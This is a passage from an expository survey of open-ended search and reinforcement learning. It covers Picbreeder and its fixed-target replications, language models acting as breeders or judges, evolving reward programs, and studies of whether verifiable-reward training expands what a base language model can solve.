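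Training the writer doesn't remove the limit. In a run by Pu and colleagues with the Python check and rewards for correct answers, the solver improved quickly for 160 steps, more slowly until step 440 while it reused old exercises, and then stagnated. In a related run, fewer than 1 per cent of new proposals were entering the training pool by the late stages. Pu and colleagues attribute this shortage to the writer, which could no longer produce enough new problems of suitable difficulty. When they relaxed the check after step 150 to admit 5 per cent of the faulty exercises, accuracy at step 500 was 48 per cent, compared with 69 per cent under the strict check. Zhao and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion parameters levelled off while larger ones kept improving beyond 200 steps, which also suggests that the limit lies in the model.

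How long gains last varies widely. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), models that learned to search for information peaked after about 50 steps, and later rounds added little. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model that learned from images it had generated was still improving in the fifth and last round, but R-Zero's decline shows that early gains may not continue.

Li and colleagues prevented that decline by adding two checks to R-Zero. They trained the solver to reject faulty questions, using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol, and used a frozen copy of the original model to compare questions and detect repetition. The new version stayed above R-Zero's best score in all ten rounds. However, its best score rose only from 51.6 per cent in the first five rounds to 51.9 over all ten, so the checks sustained the early gains but added little to them. Doubling the number of comparisons made the questions more varied but lowered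 the scores. Li and colleagues suspect that the stricter check also rejected harder versions of familiar problems, which the solver still needed.

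## Letting the objective change during the search

R-Zero's questions changed from round to round, but its rule for rewarding answers stayed the same. A search can also work without such a rule if there is another way to choose which candidates to develop along the way. On one website, people chose by breeding pictures they liked. More recent systems use a language model to choose, or select simulated creatures by whether they survive. The designer of each search may have removed the reward from the specification or only moved it somewhere less visible.

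### Picbreeder

Picbreeder opened in August 2007 and ran until about 2016. A visitor saw fifteen images, clicked on the ones they liked, and got a new set bred from those. Once satisfied, they published one image. Anyone could then "branch" it by breeding it further in their own direction.

A small network draws each image by computing each pixel's brightness from its position and its distance from the centre. The network's nodes are simple functions. A bell-shaped curve gives the same value on the left and right of the centre, so it can make a picture symmetrical, like a face. A sine wave repeats, so it can make stripes. NEAT, which also evolved the maze robots, grows the networks, and this allows more intricate pictures.

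Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report in *Picbreeder* that the site held more than 7,500 images by August 2010. One user evolved the average published image for about 20 generations, but its ancestry went back about 151 generations because 88 per cent of images branched from an earlier one. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that the site had almost 10,000 images and more than 1,000 users after seven years.

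Branching also let people with different tastes work without interfering with each other. An earlier site, the Living Image Project, pooled its visitors' votes to choose the parents of each generation. After 14 months and 8,346 votes it had completed 25 generations, and the conflicting votes made it hard to evolve anything recognisable.

One of the best-known Picbreeder images is a skull, which appeared after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who chose them were not trying to make a skull. Ratings only partly predicted which images would become such stepping stones. Top-rated images had about four times as many top-rated children as the average image, but most top-rated images had parents outside that group, which would have been lost if the site had kept only top-rated images.

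The designers chose the functions, the kinds of mutation and the lists on the front page, although nobody wrote a reward for a good picture. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) points out that an image displayed on the front page for a long time may have many more descendants than a similar one that never appeared there. A few users also did much of the judging. Ten people published over half of the top-rated images, and one person published more than 2,500 images.

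### Setting the finished pictures as targets

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six Picbreeder images and tried to evolve them again, using the same kind of network and the same mutations. A fixed reward for resemblance to the target replaced the human visitors. It compared the brightness of each pixel, and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. If a feature had the value c in the candidate and t in the target, the difference counted as

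1 − e^(−5|c − t|),

and the reward was 1 minus the square of the average difference. A run succeeded if its reward rose above 0.75, which required an average difference below 0.5. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation.

| Target | Runs solved | Average generations when solved (original) | Average connections when solved (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 of 20 | 3,774 (1) | 23.4 (5) |
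| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 (12) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 (12) | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | – (5) | – (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | – (90) | – (75) |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | – (74) | – (57) |

All six images were in the search space, since the same kind of search had already found them. The runs also did not fail for lack of time. A single failed run could examine 4.5 million images, whereas Picbreeder's users produced everything on the site in its first three years by going through about 2.1 million, in more than 140,000 generations of fifteen images each.

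Woolley and Stanley blame the use of resemblance as the reward. In the original lineage of the Eye, the images from roughly the first seven generations look nothing like an eye, so a search that rewards resemblance would have discarded them. They argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make the problem worse, because it would penalise those early images more heavily.

That is a good answer to anyone who wants a stricter comparison, but it doesn't cover broader rewards, such as one for symmetry. Their formula also gives little guidance far from the target. A feature that is off by 0.5 counts as a difference of 0.92, and one that is off by 1 counts as 0.99, so a wrong pixel and a very wrong one get almost the same reward. A target's difficulty also didn't depend only on its complexity. The Warp had taken five generations and twelve connections, fewer than the Eye, but no run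 reached it.

Other methods do better with a fixed target. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the Skull by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the error and then adjusts all the connections together. The resulting image was effectively identical to the original. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) report that quality-diversity methods also help evolution reach known Picbreeder images. The test therefore shows that resemblance to the target is a misleading guide for this kind of evolutionary search. It does not show whether another kind of search could follow the same target.

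Reaching the target may still have drawbacks. Woolley and Stanley's successful runs for the two easiest images needed about four times as many connections as the originals, because the search had assembled the picture piece by piece. Changing a single connection in the human-bred Skull could open the mouth or make an eye wink, whereas such changes in the network trained by gradient descent were more chaotic and tended to spoil the picture. This hardly matters if the skull is the end of the project, but it matters a great deal to somebody who wants to develop other images from it.

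### Whether great discoveries need a goal

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who devised novelty search, turned this experience into a general argument in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. An ambitious goal is many steps away, and the early steps seldom look like the goal. For example, the first electronic computers ran on vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for other purposes, such as detecting radio waves. People who measure progress by resemblance to the goal therefore reject things they will need. Stanley and Lehman advise them to collect whatever seems interesting and explore what it makes possible. They exempt modest goals, for which the steps are already known.

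Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) accept in *Open-endedness* that what counts as an innovation is partly subjective. Gears on a bicycle impress us only because the world has hills and we want to climb them.

Hertzmann (2022), in *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting*, replies that innovators usually have a goal, but a very general one. Stanley and Lehman describe how Elvis Presley's sound came from playing around in the studio with no plan, but Hertzmann answers that the band was there to record a good song. He also cites the Beatles' "Get Back". Paul McCartney improvised on his guitar until a melody and a chorus emerged, and the band later considered making it a protest song about immigration policy. If they had released that version, listeners would have assumed the message came first.

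Hertzmann calls such tasks underspecified problems. A painting program of this kind could vary a picture's style and particular aims, among other things, and would score the results with a model that approximates human judgement of art.

The Picbreeder test can't distinguish between these views. It compared the narrowest possible goal, one particular picture, with the choices of people who at least wanted to publish something appealing. Hertzmann would count that as a goal, and some visitors had a more specific one, such as breeding an insect. To separate the two views, Woolley and Stanley would have needed another set of runs in which a fixed model scored every image for general appeal.

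The two searches also had to meet different standards. The fixed-target runs had to produce a skull, whereas Picbreeder only had to produce something people liked, and the skull became a target afterwards. Woolley and Stanley concede that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch, so a second Picbreeder would probably fail the same test. They respond that Picbreeder's achievement is its steady supply of interesting images, of which the skull is only one. This is fair, but it changes the claim. The evidence shows that people without a shared target can produce many good pictures, but each of them could still have had a vague goal.

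Hertzmann's position also has a problem. A goal like "a good song" rules out almost nothing until somebody listens to the song, so nearly any successful work can count as having met it. Such a goal can guide a search only if a judge can recognise success, so a program that searches this way needs a judge too.

### Vision-language models in place of people

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its human users with vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. Most of their experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the start of each session, an agent saw up to 100 images from the shared archive, including top-rated, recent and random ones. It started from either one of these or a set of random images. In each of 20 generations, it chose parents from fifteen images. It then published one result with a title. Fresh copies of the model rated the published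 images from 1 to 5. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and each setting had six runs.

The comparison was with 9,758 images and their ancestry from the original site. It relied on neural networks that turn a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, so that similar things get similar lists. There were four measures:

- Semantic recall takes 1,824 nouns for common objects and scores how well the best-matching image in the archive fits each one.
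- Visual coverage picks 100 images that are far apart, and finds how large a sphere around each must be for the spheres to contain the whole archive.
- Semantic coverage does the same with one-sentence captions of the images.
- Tree balance is higher when descendants are spread evenly over the family tree, and lower when a few images have most of them.

Suppose two representatives must cover three images on a line. If the images lie at 0, 1 and 10, representatives at 0 and 10 cover them with a radius of only 1. If the images lie at 0, 5 and 10, the radius is 5. A larger radius therefore indicates a wider spread.

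| Setting | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Model, default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, no memory of earlier steps | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Model, a quarter of choices random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model, 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
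| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Every choice random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

By default, the model's archives were hardly more varied than random ones, although their pictures were easier to recognise. They contained dozens of slight variations on the same fox or fishbone. The model's lineages also differed from human ones. One human lineage went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while the model bred a car by way of an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

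Replacing a quarter of the model's choices within a session with random ones closed about a third of the gap in visual coverage. It did little to improve tree balance, because the agents kept choosing the same few images to branch. Earle and colleagues suggest that this tendency could prevent such models from driving an open-ended search.

Agents that remembered one earlier step, the default, did much better than agents that remembered none. When they remembered ten steps, the archives became repetitive again, and several runs produced many near-identical soda cans seen from above. Coverage recovered when agents remembered the whole session, but in that setting they were also told to publish something new, so the recovery may not be due to memory.

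Giving the agents personalities narrowed the gap most. A language model wrote 1,000 of them, such as a liking for the texture of overlapping feathers, or the attitude of a bored teenager who wants to break the system. Each session used one chosen at random. With only ten personalities, some agents kept to their own part of the archive, and one looking for terracotta red filled its part with almost identical red squares. With 1,000, an agent seldom found its own kind of image among those it was offered and probably had to start from another agent's.

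With 1,000 personalities, the archives had higher semantic coverage than the human archive and closed about three quarters of the visual gap. However, 10 to 20 per cent of the images in the many-personality archives were noisy patterns with no recognisable subject, which were almost absent from the other settings. Scattered captions for meaningless images can raise semantic coverage, so the score overstates how close the models came. Tree balance doesn't establish quality either, since random choice scored highest on it.

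Earle and colleagues set out to replace people with agents that had no explicit objective. But the instructions told every agent that its goal was to evolve images resembling familiar real-world objects, which is close to what semantic recall measures. Picbreeder gave its visitors no such goal. The replication is therefore a better test of Hertzmann's general kind of goal than of a search with no goal. The model found recognisable objects almost as well as people did but explored less boldly. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro and was especially prone to evolving mushrooms.

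### A language model as the judge of what is interesting

Two systems use a language model's judgement to train other agents. Stanley and Lehman worked on the first, OMNI (2024), with Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune. OMNI looks for tasks on which an agent is improving, then asks a language model which of them a person would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. An agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood might make progress on collecting two pieces, then three, and so on indefinitely. Sigaud and colleagues raised this counting problem, and selecting tasks by progress alone can't prevent it. The language model can filter out the extra pieces as minor variations. In simulated worlds, agents trained this way outperformed agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by progress alone.

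OMNI still chooses from an existing set of tasks. In OMNI-EPIC (2024), a language model writes the program for each new environment, including its reward function. For example, it might write an obstacle course with a reward for crossing quickly without touching anything red. The language model also judges whether each new task is interesting compared with earlier ones.

In both systems, the designer no longer has to define "interesting". The definition now comes from the prompt and the human writing used to train the model, where it is harder to inspect. Unless someone retrains the model, its standard stays fixed, like the rule in novelty search, even though its assessment of a particular task changes as the agent learns. The persistent favourites in the Picbreeder replication are a reason for caution about that standard, although judging pictures may differ from judging tasks.

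### Survival as the only test

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Richard Bailey (2025) argues that an agent with a fixed reward can only find new ways to meet the same objective, and that a permanent objective chosen by the modeller would end up directing behaviour. His method, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), lets a population revise its own rewards.

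The population consists of round creatures called Ents, which live on a simulated plot 20 metres square. Plants there turn light into food. Ents eat, move, pick things up, and can give one another items such as processed food or coins. Every action uses energy, and an Ent that loses too much body mass dies.

Ents learn by reinforcement learning from a reward with several components, each weighted by a coefficient. An Ent inherits these coefficients from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward each component will bring over time. When it becomes a parent, it passes on new values for both, adjusted by its own experience. No component rewards an Ent for surviving or for keeping the population alive, but Ents whose rewards lead them to starve leave fewer descendants.

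In Bailey's experiments, the population changed its behaviour without anyone adjusting the coefficients. It abandoned a harmful behaviour that was rewarded at first, did more of a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new items in its environment.

This is a real change from a fixed reward, because fixed coefficients would have kept rewarding the harmful behaviour. But Bailey still chose the reward's components, the available actions and the rule for updating the coefficients. The simulated physics also determines which behaviours are harmful, through the energy used by movement and the conditions for death. The survival condition therefore partly replaces the reward, much like the minimal criterion of Soros and Stanley. Bailey says a complete approach would also need ways to discover and reward new actions, which adjusting the existing coefficients can't do.

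### Evolving the reward programs

*Habitats* lets the components change too, because each reward is a short Python program that a language model can rewrite. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, keep a population of pairs, each made up of a reward program and a policy trained on it. One generation goes as follows:

1. Train a new policy for each new reward. Leave the surviving policies unchanged.
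2. Score every policy under every reward in the population.
3. Keep a pair only if its policy gets the highest score on its own reward and also beats random behaviour.
4. Show the scores to a language model called the Planner, which selects parents and describes in words what new rewards should encourage.
5. Have a second prompted model, the Mutator, write those rewards as programs. Test that they run, and add them to the population.

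Suppose a population playing with cards has three rewards, and the scores are these:

| Policy trained for | Sorting reward | Matching reward | Hoarding reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Matching | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Hoarding | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The matching policy beats the hoarding policy at hoarding, so the hoarding pair disappears. The other two pairs survive if they also beat random play. In one real run, a policy trained on a reward called "The Composite Arithmetic Solver" took over several other rewards in this way. The population's range of behaviour narrowed until the Planner and Mutator added new kinds of reward.

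Bolouri and colleagues tested Habitats on a card environment and three simulated bodies (a cart with a pole, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "cheetah"). They compared it with mutation without a Planner, and with rewards written independently of any parent. They measured diversity by how much the rows of the score table differ after each column is rescaled to the same range. Averaged over the four environments, final diversity was 0.38 for Habitats, 0.22 without the Planner and 0.16 for independent rewards. They ran each method only three times per environment, and the Planner had an advantage on this measure because it received the population's diversity score and was instructed to explore when the score was low.

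In a second, more independent test, Bolouri and colleagues took fifteen policies from each method's final card population and trained a controller to switch among them on ten new card tasks. After 10,000 episodes, the controller using Habitats policies won 62 per cent of its comparisons with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes, counting ties as half. The figures were 53 per cent without the Planner and 47 per cent for independent rewards. Using the controller reduces training only for someone who already has the fifteen policies, since each had trained for 20,000 episodes.

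The survival rule doesn't measure whether a behaviour is worth having. A reward for always holding a 3 could survive if its policy did so better than the other policies. Most of the guidance on what to pursue comes from the prompts, which contain examples and a request for simple rewards that lead to "interesting and diverse behaviors". For the card environment, the examples include arranging cards in patterns and matching values, and the ten new tasks include sorting and collecting three of a kind.

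The system's showcase example is a cheetah that gallops backward. Bolouri and colleagues say that behaviours like this emerged without a target, but the description of the cheetah environment, which both the Planner and the Mutator received, suggests "running backward" as a possible objective. The system still had to write a workable reward and learn the gait, but the idea was already in the description. The choice of language model also matters. In a separate comparison on the card environment, with the same survival rule and prompts, Gemini 4 Argon produced 62 per cent more diversity than the default model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Bolouri and colleagues rule out any claim of unbounded open-ended evolution because the environments, the interfaces and the number of generations are limited.

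## Reinforcement learning on language models: can a correctness reward reach beyond the base model?

In Habitats, a language model kept rewriting the rewards. Developers usually train language models to solve math and programming problems with a much simpler, fixed reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A verifier computes this reward by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running the model's program on test cases. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

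AlphaZero's network started with random weights, but RLVR usually starts with a base model already trained on an enormous amount of text. If RLVR makes the model answer more questions correctly, the model may have learned to solve problems the base model couldn't, or it may have become more reliable on problems the base model already solved occasionally. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about which of these happens, and the answer depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets.

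### How a correct answer changes the model

A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and one is drawn at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce many different answers. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used RLVR algorithm, learns from the differences between them:

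1. Sample a group of G answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. Have the verifier give each answer a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0.
3. Calculate each answer's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/(σ + ε), where r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. Adjust the model so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative advantages become less likely.

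If one answer in eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four of the eight are correct, each correct answer gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1. A rare success therefore has more influence than a common one.

In symbols, the reward moves the model's parameters in the direction

A₁∇log π(y₁|x) + A₂∇log π(y₂|x) + … + A_G∇log π(y_G|x),

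where π(yᵢ|x) is the probability of answer yᵢ to problem x, and ∇log π(yᵢ|x) is the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest. If every answer fails, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Each advantage is then (0 − 0)/(0 + ε) = 0, and the whole sum is zero, whatever the answers were. A reward of −1 for failure makes no difference, because the average is then −1 as well. The sum is also zero if every answer succeeds.

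Under GRPO, the model therefore learns nothing directly from the problems it most needs to learn. *POPE* (2026) describes the result as a feedback loop in which the model sharpens its performance on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones. However, the derivation covers only the reward's effect on one problem. The model uses the same parameters for all problems, so what it learns from an easy problem can help with a hard one on which it has never earned a reward.

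### How many attempts the base model gets

A language model gives a nonzero probability to every possible token, and therefore to every answer short enough for it to write. In this strict sense, RLVR can't take a model outside its search space, because the base model could already have produced any answer by chance. In practice, it matters how many samples that would take. An answer with probability p appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

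| Samples | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 answer | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.08% |
| 16 | 15% | 0.16% |
| 256 | 92% | 2.5% |
| 8,192 | Nearly 100% | 56% |

If a base model gives the correct answer to a problem once in 10,000 samples on average, a researcher who draws 16 samples will almost certainly conclude that the answer is beyond the model, while one who draws 8,192 will probably find it. Training also draws few samples. If it draws eight answers per problem on each of 20 passes, the chance that the correct answer ever earns a reward is 1.6 per cent, assuming its probability stays the same.

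Researchers compare models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They usually draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k for each problem as

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of four answers is correct, for example, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

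A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. The average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent, but the average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 per cent to 50.

### Better with one attempt, worse with hundreds

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

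In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter model through GRPO training and tested it on 821 mathematics problems that it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss depended on the algorithm. Of the six compared on these problems, three finished below the base model at pass@256, and the other three finished only 0.1 to 0.6 points above it.

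The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as their base models. One base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed four that its starting model had solved.

When k is high, a model can score well by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked them at random would "solve" about 64 per cent of the problems in 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school-level questions, and to five of six in AIME (leaving out one ambiguous case). The programming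 results support the same conclusion, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

Yue and colleagues suggest that the base model's existing tendencies make learning possible but also limit what training can reach. In their view, almost any answer that departs from those tendencies is nonsense and receives no reward, so training reinforces what the base model already tends to write. They contrast this with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

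Later studies have found similar patterns. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that models recalled facts much better after RL training than before it when given up to 64 attempts, but that the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. This is to be expected, since a reward that only marks answers right or wrong can hardly teach a model a fact it has never encountered.

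### ProRL and the questions it lost

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would eventually surpass the base model. In 2025, NVIDIA tried this on a model of 1.5 billion parameters with a method called ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning). ProRL trains for many more steps than usual and uses several measures to keep the model exploring, such as periodically resetting the reference model from which it must not drift too far. NVIDIA reported that the extra steps could expand the range of problems a model can solve. According to Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) in *RL Grokking Recipe*, the evidence came from two-dimensional puzzles formed from letters, on which the base model did poorly.

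*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) tested this claim question by question. The researchers sampled up to 8,192 answers per mathematics question, up to 16,384 for some puzzles, and 1,024 or 2,048 for other subjects. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL's model and its base model both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. The base model alone solved 175, and the trained model alone solved 48, only 9 of them in mathematics.

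Much of ProRL's apparent gain over the base model disappeared when both models had more attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised the success rate at one attempt from 12 to 96 per cent, but both models solved every question with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28 per cent at one attempt and the base model 4 per cent, but at 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30 per cent and the base model 40. ProRL kept its lead on three other tasks up to the largest number of attempts tested, so its claim holds for some tasks but not all.

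Chance also affects these counts. If a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of solving a question on each attempt and is run twice with 8,192 attempts each time, there is a nearly 50% chance that it will solve the question in only one of the runs. Some of the 48 gains may be due to chance. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why losses were more than three times as common. All eight trained models in Wu and colleagues' main comparison lost more questions than they gained, although the margin was small for the larger ones. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 and lost 23.

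Wu and colleagues also trained the same base model on the same problems with two methods, imitation of written solutions and RLVR. Imitation maintained or raised the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while RLVR lowered it on four. On one of those four, the base model solved 63 per cent of questions within 256 attempts, the model trained by imitation 67 per cent and the RLVR model 55 per cent, although the RLVR model solved the most with a single attempt.

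*Moving the Mean Toward the Known Good, Not Beyond It* (Ono Filho, 2026) reports a related experiment that used a graded score instead of a right-or-wrong reward. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote rules for packing items into as few bins as possible, then repeatedly trained on its own best rules. In each of three repetitions, its average rule wasted about two percentage points less space. Its best rules matched a classic rule but never beat it. A control model trained on randomly chosen working rules was worse on average, but it beat the classic rule in 7 of 24 cases. The model learned by imitating its own successes rather than through RLVR, and for only five rounds, but the experiment shows how rewarding the best candidates can raise the average while making exceptional ones rarer.

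### Borrowing 4 per cent of the tokens

If the trained model mostly solves problems that were already within the base model's reach, training may have changed only a few of its token choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this by running a 4-billion-parameter base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. At each step, they compared the two models' most likely tokens. If these differed, they inserted the trained model's token; otherwise, the base model chose the next token as usual.

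They needed the trained model for only about 4 per cent of tokens. Pass@1 was 10.0 per cent for the base model, 19.3 for the trained model and 18.4 for the combination, which therefore recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. (The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 77 to 109.)

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the base model do the same recovered 35 per cent of the improvement. Most of the rest depended on choosing the right token at the right point. Starting with "Alright" and then inserting the base model's own most likely token where the two models' choices differed gave a pass@1 of only 14.7 per cent. A fixed rule for inserting "Wait", which the trained model often wrote before checking its work, lowered pass@1 to 4.5 per cent.

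The base model wrote 96 per cent of each solution, which is good evidence that it already had most of the skills it needed. But the other 4 per cent is about 250 tokens in an average answer, and every borrowed token also influences what the base model writes next. The combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

The comparison at 256 attempts suggests that training does more than narrow a model's range. The base model solved 61.6 per cent of the problems, the trained model 61.4 and the combination 67.5. The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Training seems to have taught the model useful decisions, but also to have made its answers less varied and so hidden some of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that training created solutions unavailable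 to the base model.

### Getting a first reward

To train a model on problems it never solves, researchers have to score some of its failed answers higher than others. Sun and colleagues did this with partial credit. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for these factories, so no model could have seen it before. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours.

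A model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts suggests an average success rate below about 1 in 4,000. Training with a reward only for complete solutions produced no improvement, as expected from the zero-gradient argument.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. A program that passes six tests out of ten now gets a higher reward than one that passes three, so the advantages are no longer zero. This reward soon stopped helping, and after about 100 steps the model still almost never wrote a complete solution. Partial credit can be deceptive, like distance to the goal in a maze. For example, a program that accepts every robot passes every test where the robot should be accepted, but it is no closer to recognising a sequence.

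The partly trained model was nevertheless a stepping stone. When Sun and colleagues switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model's success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose rapidly to nearly 100 per cent. At their standard settings, 450 steps involve about 346,000 attempts, so even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced about 35 rewarded solutions. The trained model went on to solve all 100 test puzzles.

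The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and levelled off without the model producing a complete solution. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. Practice on recognising colour patterns prepared the model for the original family, but practice on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers did not.

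A second set of tasks in DELTA tested how far new skills transfer, using categories based on Boden's. The model learned to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving containers. It could then combine skills it had learned separately, succeeding 60 to 70 per cent of the time on some combinations. Its success rate stayed near zero on the transformative tests, which involved qualitatively different motion such as perfectly repeating paths.

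A teacher can also supply the first success. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models in three rounds, each of which went as follows:

1. Sample 256 answers to every training problem to find out which ones the model can solve, and how easily.
2. Choose ten problems that it solves only rarely and ten that it just fails to solve.
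3. Train the model briefly on a teacher's solutions to these twenty problems.
4. Run ordinary GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include both solvable and very hard ones.

On three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The five base models left 538 problems unsolved, counting a problem once for each model that missed it. The trained versions solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that their base models had solved.

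Some of the starting scores look too low, however. One of the five base models had already been distilled from a strong reasoning model, yet it solved no AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7 per cent within 256 attempts. The test setup may have hidden abilities the models already had, perhaps by limiting the length of their answers. If so, training could have raised the scores partly by teaching the models to finish within that limit.

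*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) also found that a teacher helps, using different models and a different method. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model solved 57.8 per cent of 90 AIME problems when given 256 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 60.0 per cent, a gain of two problems, and the best teacher-guided method raised it to 70.0 per cent. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) instead rewrites unsolved problems in easier formats until the model earns a reward, and reports that what the model learns carries over to the original versions.

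In all these cases, somebody added information that the original reward and problems did not contain. Partial credit indicates which failures are better than others, a teacher shows what a solution looks like, and an easier version of a problem narrows down the possible answers. This would explain why Yue and colleagues found so little expansion, since they studied models trained with only the correctness reward.

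### Gains without a teacher or a new reward

Outside help is not always necessary. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that RLVR does enable models to solve new problems, but that losses elsewhere outweigh the gains. They point out that one success in eight attempts suggests a success rate of about 1 in 8. At that rate, the chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is already

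1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶,

which is 1 for all practical purposes. More training on this problem can't improve its pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied and so cost it other problems. In one of their runs, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the problems raised pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6.

The argument has exceptions, because a single success may be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will occasionally solve it within eight, but its pass@256 on that problem is only 23 per cent, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Yuan and colleagues are probably still right about most problems that the model has solved at least once.

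They tested the idea by updating the model only on problems for which all eight answers had failed. Even without a teacher or partial credit, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. When they trained on problems with higher success rates instead, pass@256 fell, and higher rates led to larger drops.

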